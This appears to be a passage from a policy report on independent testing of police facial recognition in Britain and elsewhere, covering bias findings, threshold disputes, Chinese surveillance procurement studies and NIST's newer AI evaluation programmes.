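*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes the test. NPL recruited 405 people aged 12 to 76, mostly from agencies that supply film extras. The youngest were police cadets. In July and August 2022, the volunteers walked past police cameras during five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff, among about 132,000 members of the public. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every pass, so NPL could count how often the system missed a volunteer.

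The police left the volunteers off their watchlists to avoid disrupting the operations. NPL saved the video and later ran it against a list of 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The list was about 20 times as large as any the police had used, which gave the testers more false matches to study.

The cameras, crowds and light were real, but some conditions favoured the software. Every day was bright and sunny. NPL asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones and photographed them within a day or two of their walks, whereas a custody picture may be years old. In Cardiff the temperature reached 33°C and the cameras failed. With the replacement camera, the software recognised far fewer volunteers until NPL changed its settings and reran the video, so the published figures are better than the police would have got that afternoon.

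### Seven people

At its default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised volunteers on 89% of their passes. With the volunteers off the watchlist, 12 of about 4,000 passes (0.3%) produced a false match. Mansfield divided this rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a watchlist of 10,000 people, and got 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000. At that rate, the some 38,000 people who walked past on the busiest day of the test would have produced about six false alerts. Earlier versions of the software had recognised 72% of people on the list and falsely matched about 1 in 1,000, even with shorter watchlists.

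The false matches were not evenly spread. The table shows how many volunteers of each group the software falsely matched at least once:

| Threshold | Passes recognised | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 89% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

(The row for 0.60 uses looser face detection settings than the others, so it recognises slightly more people than the row below it.)

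White volunteers made 45% of the passes. Mansfield found a statistically significant imbalance against Black people at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, but not at 0.6, and recommended that police use 0.6 or above where they could. Police have relied on the result at 0.6 ever since.

Pete Fussey, a professor who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's trials, objected that the force's claims of no bias rested on "just seven false matches", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. He is right that the sample was small. None of the seven people was white. If every volunteer had been equally prone to false matches, the chance that none would be white was only about 2%. This calculation is rough and was made after the result was known, so it doesn't prove that the software was biased at a threshold of 0.6, but the result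 is poor evidence that it was unbiased. Mansfield separately used still photographs to estimate the false positive rate at the same threshold with a London watchlist of 10,000. The estimate was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men and below 1 in 10,000 for white men.

Under one of NPL's criteria, a system is "equitable" if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A test with fewer people is less likely to find a significant difference, so it is easier to pass. The software only just met this criterion for misses. It recognised Black women 83% of the times they walked past the camera, compared with 90% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.051 against a cut-off of 0.05.

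Fussey also complained that NPL had not assessed false matches at 0.64, the threshold the Metropolitan Police use. NPL did test that threshold and found no false matches. This is good evidence that false alerts are rare at 0.64, but testers can't compare error rates between groups when there are no errors. The force's count of 12 false alerts among more than three million faces also suggests a rate far below 1 in 6,000, but 12 errors are too few to compare rates by race with confidence.

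Even rare false alerts can harm people. Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that London's cameras wrongly flagged him and that officers detained him for 30 minutes, until he proved who he was.

### Back on the street

South Wales Police had paused live face recognition over concerns about discrimination and said they would resume after NPL's report, according to LBC's *Police hail improved accuracy of facial recognition tech as campaigners urge ban*. The Metropolitan Police had also paused and said the study gave them the confidence to start again, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

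Jeremy Vaughan, the chief constable of South Wales, said the study confirmed that the force's use of the technology "does not discriminate on the grounds of gender, age or race". This went beyond NPL's finding, which covered the software at particular thresholds but not officers' choices of watchlist, location and whom to stop. Big Brother Watch (2023) read the same report as confirming "significant race and sex biases" that police could reduce through their settings. In *Greater public understanding and oversight still required over police use* (2023), the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy welcomed the independent testing but wanted more oversight.

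The Court of Appeal had found that a force knew too little about its software. The test answered that objection by giving the force more information, and in that sense it worked as the law intended. It also removed an obstacle to scanning crowds, so campaigners who oppose the practice took little comfort from it.

NPL has reused the volunteers' images to test other systems, including a live system from Corsight, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. Reuse makes the results easier to compare, but it also means police across Britain are judging several products on the faces of the same 400 or so people.

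### The national database search

Every police force in England and Wales can search the Police National Database with a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera or doorbell. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police run around 25,000 face searches a month. Software from the company Cognitec returns possible matches, and an operator reviews them and passes any likely match to an investigator.

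In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the testers used still photographs of 401 of the volunteers and a gallery of about 180,000 custody pictures. They ran 3,513 searches for people in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches. With a threshold, the results were as follows (the scale differs from that of NEC's software, so a 0.8 here doesn't correspond to a 0.8 there):

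| Threshold | Right person found | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black men was 0.4%, much lower than for Black women. Only about 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

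Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives, but the software then missed people of some races more often than others. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. A police force might reasonably prefer these misses to false positives, because a miss means losing a lead, while a false match can bring an innocent person under suspicion.

The innocent person in this case is somebody whom police once photographed in custody and whose face the software rates as similar to the suspect's. Most false candidates share the race and sex of the person in the search image, so a search for an unknown Black woman tends to put other Black women on the list. NPL calculated that if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests, Black women would account for about 1% of searches but 9% of the false candidates ranked first at a threshold of 0.7.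 The 9% figure would probably be lower in the real database, because NPL's gallery had equal numbers of each group.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test describes these results more mildly. It reports that the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, and that "in a limited set of circumstances" it was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, have refused to disclose the setting police use. But if the 99% comes from NPL's threshold results, the setting must be about 0.8 or lower, where the bias is large. The real database is also about 100 times as large as the test gallery, so false matches should be more common at any threshold.

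### Who knew, and when

The Home Office had signs of the problem by 2022. It had upgraded the search software the year before, and in its own tests, the new version returned seven times as many correct matches. The new version also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its results differed across racial groups. The Home Office commissioned the independent test in winter 2023, alongside work to significantly increase the number of face searches.

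Liberty Investigates and the Guardian revealed that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses internal documents from the chiefs' council to describe the response. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

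At 25,000 searches a month, a fall from 56% to 14% means about 10,500 fewer searches that return a candidate. The forces counted these as lost leads, but nobody has published how many would have led to the right person. On NPL's good photographs, even raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 in 100 true matches. Police images are often much worse, and a true match from a blurred picture can easily score below a strict threshold. So the higher setting probably removed some real suspects along with many strangers. The council could have had the discarded candidates checked before it decided, to find out what proportion were real suspects.

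The police had a reasonable argument for a low threshold. A search produces a list for people to check, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrest from a database search, though nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match. Fussey replied that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The police case would also have been stronger if the chiefs had made it openly when they reversed the decision.

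In spring 2025, with the lower threshold back in place, the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate wanted forces to be required to check an investigation's images against the national database before closing it. Forces ran more than 250,000 such searches in 2024.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025. Emily Keaney, its deputy commissioner, said it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told", even though the ICO was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)). The Home Office published the test on 4 December, the day it opened a consultation on new laws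 for the technology. The newspaper account of the reversal followed within days.

Several of the elected commissioners who oversee police forces were blunter, saying in a statement from their association (APCC, 2025) that the absence of known harm to any individual was "more by luck than design". They added that people had known about the failures for some time without telling the communities affected.

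NPL measured the bias accurately, and the police chiefs understood the result well enough to fix most of it within weeks. The fix did not last because the body that could impose it could also withdraw it without answering to anyone outside. A finding like this protects people only if someone with authority has to act on it. The equality duty required the police to "have due regard" to discrimination, which meant they had to consider the problem but not necessarily fix it. A court could have ruled on whether they had considered it enough, as the Court of Appeal did in 2020, but nobody could bring a case about the bias without knowing it existed.

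### A better algorithm, with adjustable settings

The Home Office responded mainly by replacing the software. It chose an algorithm from Idemia through an open competition that included trials in its own test environment. NPL then tested the algorithm and, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), found settings at which it was highly accurate with no significant differences between groups. The replacement should be an improvement for the people in the database, and it came about partly because of the testing.

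But a fair setting helps only while police keep using it. The Home Office recommends settings based on NPL's evidence and says police can consider changes "as a matter of operational policy". If forces complain again about too few leads, the same chiefs could lower the threshold again.

The replacement has also been slow. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be in use during 2026. In November 2026 it said that forces could start using it in 2027. At the usual rate, police will have run more than half a million searches between the reversal in October 2024 and the new algorithm's arrival.

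Meanwhile the Home Office and the police relied on people to check the results. The police reissued training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the inspectorate to examine how forces used the search. The inspectors reported on 11 November 2026 and found the checks unreliable, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Some users searched with pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

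The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, more than two years after the chiefs had learned of the problem. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the chiefs' council, welcomed the inspectors' acknowledgement of the technology's "exciting possibilities".

The ICO had meanwhile audited several forces, and in August 2026 it urged the police to follow its recommendations on handling data (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). Essex Police had paused live face recognition before its audit, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The pause was voluntary, so Essex could also have chosen to keep using the technology.

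### More cameras and a promised law

Live face recognition spread while the argument about the database continued. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. The government spent £11 million to triple the number of camera vans available to forces.

The Metropolitan Police also tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, between October 2025 and March 2026. The Home Office credits them with 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also cites a 10.5% fall in crime in the area from the previous year, though comparing two years can't show how much of the fall the cameras caused. The force said it had scanned almost half a million people with one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that the force had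 not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the claim.

Ministers cited independent testing to support this expansion, as the police had in 2023. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, said that the algorithm in the government-funded vans "has already been independently tested". It described the new database algorithm as "without bias", a stronger claim than the department's earlier statement that NPL had found settings with no significant differences.

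The same announcement promised a law that would require police to have their technology independently tested for bias by age, sex and race, and would limit face recognition to cases where officers believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog would set standards with the government and monitor the police. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) confirms only that the government "intends to introduce" such a framework.

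In 2025 the ICO and the police commissioners could do little more than complain, so an injunction would be a much stronger response. But the proposal so far requires a test without specifying what result a system must achieve, or what a force must do if the system falls short. To prevent a repeat of October 2024, the law would need to require police to give the watchdog the results as soon as they have them, and to get its consent before lowering a threshold that was raised to reduce bias.

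## Did testing speed up deployment?

British ministers cited independent testing while paying for more police camera vans, and American border officials cited a NIST ranking when Congress questioned them. One could argue from cases like these that testing led governments to deploy more surveillance than they otherwise would have, because it improved face recognition, helped buyers find products that worked and gave officials an answer to objections.

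It is hard to establish that testing sped up deployment, because nobody can observe what the same governments would have done without the tests. The evidence has to come from the order of events, and from cases where software scored well but was not used or where police used software that had no score.

### Better software

NIST's work on text search offers some evidence that shared tests speed up research. In its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), research groups compete to find relevant documents. According to NIST, participants have doubled the number of useful documents that a search returns, and most commercial search engines use technology that first appeared there. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) estimates that every dollar NIST and its partners invested produced $3 to $5 of benefits for researchers. NIST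 commissioned the study, so it is not independent.

There is less evidence for face recognition. MIT's score on photographs taken on different days rose after the FERET testers identified these as a weakness. Raji and Fried credit FERET's photographs, along with government competitions and research funding, with sparking academic interest in the field.

The main rival explanation is that web photographs and deep learning produced the gains. In 2007 academics released Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of more than 13,000 photographs from the web, and many similar collections followed. In 2014 Facebook researchers trained a neural network called DeepFace on four million of the company's own images, almost 300 times as many as FERET's team had taken. DeepFace cut the previous best error on Labeled Faces in the Wild by 27%. No government supplied those images, and NIST's free tests had brought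 little progress between 2010 and 2013.

However, this objection only casts doubt on the importance of government tests. Facebook's researchers still used a shared public benchmark to show that their method worked. Without NIST, developers could have competed on academic benchmarks, but those lacked the strict thresholds that watchlists and national galleries need. Software for those uses would probably have arrived somewhat later, and the delay might have been longer for recognition from drones and towers.

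### Easier purchases

Testing could have sped up deployment only after the software improved. Buyers who can't tell good software from bad have a reason to wait. A public score removes some of that doubt, but it encourages them to buy only if the score is good. NIST's 2002 test gave buyers reliable information, and NIST used it to advise against large-scale face searches.

The best-documented purchases are the FBI's new search algorithm and the State Department's choice of Idemia, and both drew on NIST results. These cases show that scores influenced which product an agency bought, but not that they persuaded anyone to take up face recognition. The FBI was replacing software it already used.

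An upgrade can still increase surveillance by an existing user, because a search that produces more leads is worth running more often. British police complained when a stricter threshold cut the number of possible matches from their national database, so they evidently care how many the software returns. Measuring this effect would require knowing how many searches an agency ran before and after an upgrade, and how many it would have run without it.

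Other agencies' use of face recognition did not follow test scores. Federal officers used Clearview AI before it entered NIST's test, while police in Virginia reported almost no use of algorithms the state had approved based on their scores. London's police continued using live face recognition after eight trials in the city between 2016 and 2018 in which, according to Raji and Fried, 96% of the identifications were wrong. New York's transit authority, however, abandoned a pilot after the software failed to identify anyone.

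### Political cover

The argument that testing sped up deployment is strongest in Britain. Two police forces had paused live face recognition, and both resumed after the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test. One had lost in court partly because it lacked evidence on whether the technology discriminated, and the test supplied that evidence. Without the test, the forces would have had to find other evidence or risk losing in court. They might well have found some, so the test may have affected when they resumed more than whether they did.

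NIST scores mattered less in Virginia, where lawmakers seem to have acted mainly out of concern for public safety, and at Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose programme was already running.

In all three places, officials wanted face recognition before they had the test result. Without that result, they might have found another justification, such as the number of arrests, which the Metropolitan Police also cite. A test can make permission easier to get, but someone still has to want the technology and pay for it.

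### Demand before the tests

Governments wanted automatic face recognition long before they tested it. In 1964 the computer scientist Woodrow Bledsoe, funded by an undisclosed intelligence agency, tried to match a photograph to a book of mugshots by computer, but his program could process only about 40 pictures an hour. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress ordered biometric checks at the border before NIST ran its 2002 test.

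Demand can't be the whole explanation either, since three decades of official interest after Bledsoe's work produced no system that police could rely on. Demand could have an effect only with money, data and better methods. China provides the best evidence of what happens when a government supplies money and data on a large scale.

### What police contracts did for Chinese firms

Economists have measured this in three linked studies. In the first, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether access to police data helps companies develop products. They identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms, nearly the whole industry, and matched them to almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They also counted the software each firm registered with the government.

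A firm that works for the police can gain access to images it could not collect itself. One contract, in Heilongjiang Province, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The economists could not directly measure the data each firm received, so they used the number of high-resolution cameras per person in the prefecture, an administrative area below the province. A contract counted as data-rich if the prefecture had more cameras per person than the median.

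They then compared firms before and after their first police contract, and compared the change at firms with data-rich contracts to the change at firms with data-scarce ones. This removes the benefits that any police contract brings, such as income and reputation. Over three years, the data-rich contracts led to these additional products per firm:

| Intended customer | Extra products | Increase on the level before the contract |
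|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 1.9 | 20.2% |
| Government | 2.9 | 51.9% |

The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, which supports a causal reading. Firms with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, but controlling for this barely changed the result. The main weakness is that a count of registered products doesn't measure their accuracy.

### Unrest and purchases

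The second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined why the police were buying face recognition. It added news records of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases of surveillance cameras also rose.

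Unrest might be more common in places that were about to buy the technology anyway, for instance because their economies were growing. So the economists also looked only at the variation in unrest predicted by local weather, which the police don't control, on days with unrest elsewhere in China. The estimated effect on purchases was larger this way, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

The purchases also seem to have curbed unrest. Where the police had accumulated one standard deviation more face recognition, weather that usually favours unrest had about a quarter less effect. With cameras included, the reduction was about half. These estimates are less secure, because the police did not distribute the technology at random. Purchases by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect of this kind, which gives the estimates some support.

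Within two years of a first police contract that followed unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Its likelihood of starting to export also tripled, though from a low base, since the economists found only 176 export deals across the industry.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression contributes to China's AI innovation and that AI contributes to the country's political stability. They don't claim that it is the main cause in either case.

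### From home demand to exports

The third study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 deals for the technology between 36 exporting and 136 importing countries from 2008 to 2021. China had 250 of the deals and the United States 215. China sold to 83 of the hundred largest economies and the United States to 57.

To check whether China exports a lot of every advanced technology, they compared surveillance AI with others, such as robotics and genomics. They estimate that China's advantage over other exporters, measured as the chance of trading with a given country, was 47 percentage points greater in surveillance AI than in those technologies. China's lead over the United States in the number of deals is much smaller, so China stands out more for how many countries it reaches than for how many deals it makes.

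China was also 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies, relative to its other advanced exports. The American figure was close to zero. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, just as Chinese police were more likely to buy when there was unrest in China.

The data on deals come from company announcements and news reports, and include some sales to private customers. The export study gives similar results when it leaves out the United States, whose firms might not announce sales to autocracies. The study attributes China's lead partly to government subsidies and partly to police demand at home, which gave firms income and data.

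### How much is left for the tests

In these studies, the Chinese state did much of what FERET's managers had done. It set a problem, paid firms to work on it and gave them images they could not have collected themselves. It did not need to publish any firm's score. By 2014, three years before NIST began its continuous test, the state's procurement records showed 1,899 face recognition contracts and about 755,000 surveillance cameras.

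The studies make demand the better explanation for deployment in China, but they can't rule out that testing contributed. Yitu and Hikvision, two of the firms in the economists' data, both took first places in NIST's tests. The two studies of Chinese firms also control for anything that affected the whole industry in the same period, so their results would not show whether a public benchmark helped every developer at once. A researcher could get closer to an answer by adding NIST ranks to the data and checking whether firms won more contracts after a high rank than similar firms that narrowly missed one.

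Cheap equipment is another rival explanation. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* describes surveillance technologies as "fast, cheap, and increasingly ubiquitous". Cheap cameras make a citywide network easier to afford. But Beraja and colleagues found that in China, cameras alone did not reduce later unrest, while cameras combined with face recognition did. Cameras and accurate software therefore make each other more valuable. If testing improved the software even slightly, cheap cameras would have increased the effect of that improvement.

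Testing probably sped up deployment, but by less than demand, data and deep learning did. The clearest example is the return of live face recognition in Britain in 2023. For the technology as a whole, tests seem to have brought forward software that works in very large galleries, perhaps by a few years at most. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, and a good study of contracts and rankings could overturn it.

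### The civil liberties case for public tests

Some of the best-known opponents of face surveillance want more testing, which would be surprising if tests mainly helped to sell the technology. After NIST's 2019 report on race, sex and age, Lauren Chambers of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts called published independent tests "one of the most important tools" against government face surveillance. Writing on Privacy SOS, Chambers asked for more audits, covering more algorithms and more kinds of photographs.

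Chambers described the technology as "dangerous when it works" and did not think a good score would make it acceptable. The same article called on legislators to pause government use. The tests were meant to provide evidence for that pause and to pressure companies that avoided scrutiny. Amazon said its Rekognition service could not be downloaded for testing outside its own cloud. Chambers replied that 99 other developers had packaged their software for NIST.

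Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, one of the technology's leading critics in Congress, took a similar position in March 2026. At a confirmation hearing for Arvind Raman, the nominee for NIST director, Markey asked him to commit to continuing the tests and keeping the results fully public, according to Biometric Update. Raman began by expressing support for the president's AI plan, and Markey interrupted to demand a yes or no. Raman then said he did not know the programme's exact status but would make sure NIST continued to lead in measuring AI systems. Markey was disappointed and warned against policies that would create an "Orwellian nation".

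Markey's question rested on the fact that the government was already using these tools. Ending the tests would not stop that use, and the public would have much weaker evidence of how accurate the tools were. Vendors would still publish their own accuracy claims, academics would still run benchmarks, and campaigners would still test products they could buy. Raji and Fried recount that the ACLU tested Rekognition in 2018 and the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress. That result was vivid, but it covered one product, whereas NIST's 2019 report compared most of the industry.

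Governments would lose less than critics without public tests. The FBI, CBP and the Home Office have all run tests or measured accuracy themselves, and a large buyer can ask a supplier for a private trial. Without a public test, there would often be a private one instead. The test of Britain's police database, for example, was private at first. A private test can inform a purchase just as well, but it gives critics no results to use.

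It is as hard to show that published tests have restrained surveillance as it is to show that they have spread it. There is no clear example of a government that stopped using face recognition because of NIST's 2019 report.

### The cases compared

The last column of the table gives the best-documented effect of each test. Some tests affected research, purchasing or permission to use the technology, and others served as warnings.

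| Case | Who commissioned the test | What it measured | Who had to act on it | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET to BRIAR, from 1993 | Defense Department, NIST, IARPA | Accuracy on tasks the sponsors chose | Programme managers | Research: new priorities and funding decisions |
| Border test, 2002 | NIST and partners, after a mandate from Congress | Accuracy on visa photographs | Congress and border officials | Warning: advice against large-scale searches, with unclear influence |
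| Continuous test, from 2017 | NIST | Misses and false positives | Nobody | Research: probably a small share of the gain |
| FBI and State Department purchases | NIST | Accuracy of competing products | Nobody; the agencies chose to use it | Purchasing: choice of product |
| Report on race, sex and age, 2019 | NIST | Error rates by group | Nobody | Warning: new standards and better software, but no clear halt |
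| Virginia's law, 2022 | NIST | Accuracy, with a 98% minimum | State purchasing office | Permission: a condition for police use, with almost no use reported |
| Russian and Chinese developers | University of Washington, NIST | Accuracy on web and government photographs | Nobody | None on police purchases; companies advertised their ranks |
| British live face recognition, 2023 | Two police forces | Misses and false matches by group | The same forces | Permission: both resumed use |
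| British national database, 2025 | Home Office | Misses and false positives by group | Police chiefs | Warning: a stricter threshold, soon reversed |

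## Face recognition testing as a model for testing AI systems

NIST's face recognition test has become a precedent for testing other kinds of AI. Researchers and an AI company have proposed copying it, and in 2026 NIST began a similar test of general AI models. Another part of NIST tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and far less of that work is public.

### Proposals to copy the test

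In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments continuously measure what AI systems can do and how people use them. One of their examples was NIST's 2019 report on how face recognition accuracy varies by race, sex and age. They saw it as a periodic audit that governments could make continuous, and expected the results to embarrass companies into fixing the disparities.

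They also expected measurement to give governments influence over what developers build. For robotics, which is expensive to test, they wrote that better evaluation "could help speed up progress". They wanted the same tests to encourage research and to show governments how much it had advanced.

Face recognition is an awkward example for Whittlestone and Clark. They listed its rapid spread through companies such as Clearview AI among the problems that better information would make easier to handle. But the US government had been testing face recognition since 1993. Officials lacked information about who was using it and on whose photographs. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to monitor deployment, which in this case would have helped more than another accuracy score.

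Two years later Anthropic, the AI company where Clark worked, made a more specific proposal in *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023). It asked Congress for $15 million and 22 more staff for NIST's AI work, which would have doubled the number of people doing it. With the money, NIST could build a voluntary testbed for language models, based on the face test. Developers would use it to catch risks before release and to compare their models with the best available. Anthropic called the face test a "proof point" that a testbed can both improve safety and promote innovation.

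That holds for harms caused by mistakes, such as the false matches in NIST's 2019 report. But when software causes harm by working well, competition to improve it adds to the harm.

### Video monitoring in NIST's new test

On 27 July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation. Like the face recognition test, it is voluntary, uses sequestered data and publishes scores under the developers' names. It has started with three tests and results from a single example model, but NIST (2026) plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks and datasets. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the programme will benefit the public by helping to accelerate AI innovation.

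In one of the first tests, models read measurements from quantum devices, and in another they check variations in human genomes. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) describes the third, in which a model is given three frames from a video and must answer yes or no to whether they show evidence of a public safety event. The videos are scripted and mostly filmed from a distance. The test plan doesn't define a public safety event, but VentureBeat's *The utopian promise and dystopian potential of real-time detection* reports that an earlier NIST dataset for similar work included assaults, medical emergencies and building fires.

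The scoring formula punishes false alarms heavily. It treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that only 1% of cases contain an event, which gives:

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers "no" gets a score of 1. The test has 3,000 sets of frames, so each false alarm adds at least 0.66. A model that raises two false alarms therefore does worse than one that always answers "no".

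This strictness makes sense for an emergency dispatcher. A city that checked 100 cameras once a minute would make 144,000 checks a day, and even one false alarm in every 1,980 checks would produce 73 false alarms a day. A model that scored well would let a small staff monitor far more cameras, which is a power-relevant capability even though the model doesn't identify anyone. NIST intends to add harder tasks as models improve.

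NIST ran yearly evaluations from 2008 to 2016 of systems that looked for people doing particular things in airport surveillance footage, as its *TRECVID 2016 Evaluation for Surveillance Event Detection* explains. The new test is for general models that can answer questions about any image. A company could learn from it that a model it built to interpret charts and personal photographs ranks first at monitoring security camera footage.

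Any outside organisation with a suitable private dataset can also offer it to NIST with a task and get back measurements of how top models perform. This would fix a weakness of the face test, which scores software on NIST's photographs and not the buyer's. But a police or immigration agency could also propose a surveillance task and have developers compete at it. NIST expects to handle sensitive operational data eventually, but in the early phases it will choose datasets by how easy they are to include and how much impact they are likely to have. The road map has no separate check on whether better performance at the task would be dangerous.

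### The Center's work on advanced models

A separate unit of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests the most advanced models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took this name in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five aims for the Center. The first was to support the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". Testing can serve that aim, because a hospital or bank may hesitate to buy a model that nobody independent has checked. But a unit that is supposed to promote AI adoption also has a reason to play down bad results.

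The Center gets access to models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the companies agreed to supply models with few or no guardrails, so that testers can see what the models can do, including what guardrails would normally block. The Center shares the results with the developers in confidence.

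NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not surveillance, as examples of risks. The Center has, however, done one kind of test that bears on political control. In his AI Action Plan, the president asked it to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor their answers. The request did not cover American models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that the Center had reportedly stopped publishing such findings.

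### The classified benchmark

In June 2026 President Trump put intelligence and security officials in charge of the main test of AI models' hacking ability. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified benchmark of what the models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST's director is only consulted on the process, and developers see the assessments "as appropriate".

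Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement, so a high score does not require anyone to delay a release.

Little is publicly known about how the benchmark works. In August a White House official told Reuters that the tests were final but gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, called the test "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He pointed out that a company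 that declines to share its model still can't refuse the label.

In June officials told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the Center had stopped publishing its research, and that by November it had no permanent leader and its staff were answering to the White House.

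The halt was partial. NIST's news list for the Center shows assessments of three Chinese models after the June order, as well as guidance for evaluators, but no assessment devoted to an American model. One of the three, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was conducted jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute and compared Kimi K3 with other models on turning a known software flaw into a working attack. In the face test, American and Chinese companies appear in the same table under the same conditions. Outsiders now have less information for comparing the hacking ability of the newest American models.

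### Where the analogy fails

Face recognition is unusually easy to score because, apart from clerical errors and some confusion over twins, the tester knows whether two photographs show the same person. Many questions about general models have no known answers to score against. To learn whether a model would help somebody make a weapon, testers have to estimate its uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than without it. The result depends on whom they recruit, how long those people get, and what other tools they may use. NIST is still working out how to do this. It published draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is taking comments until February 2027.

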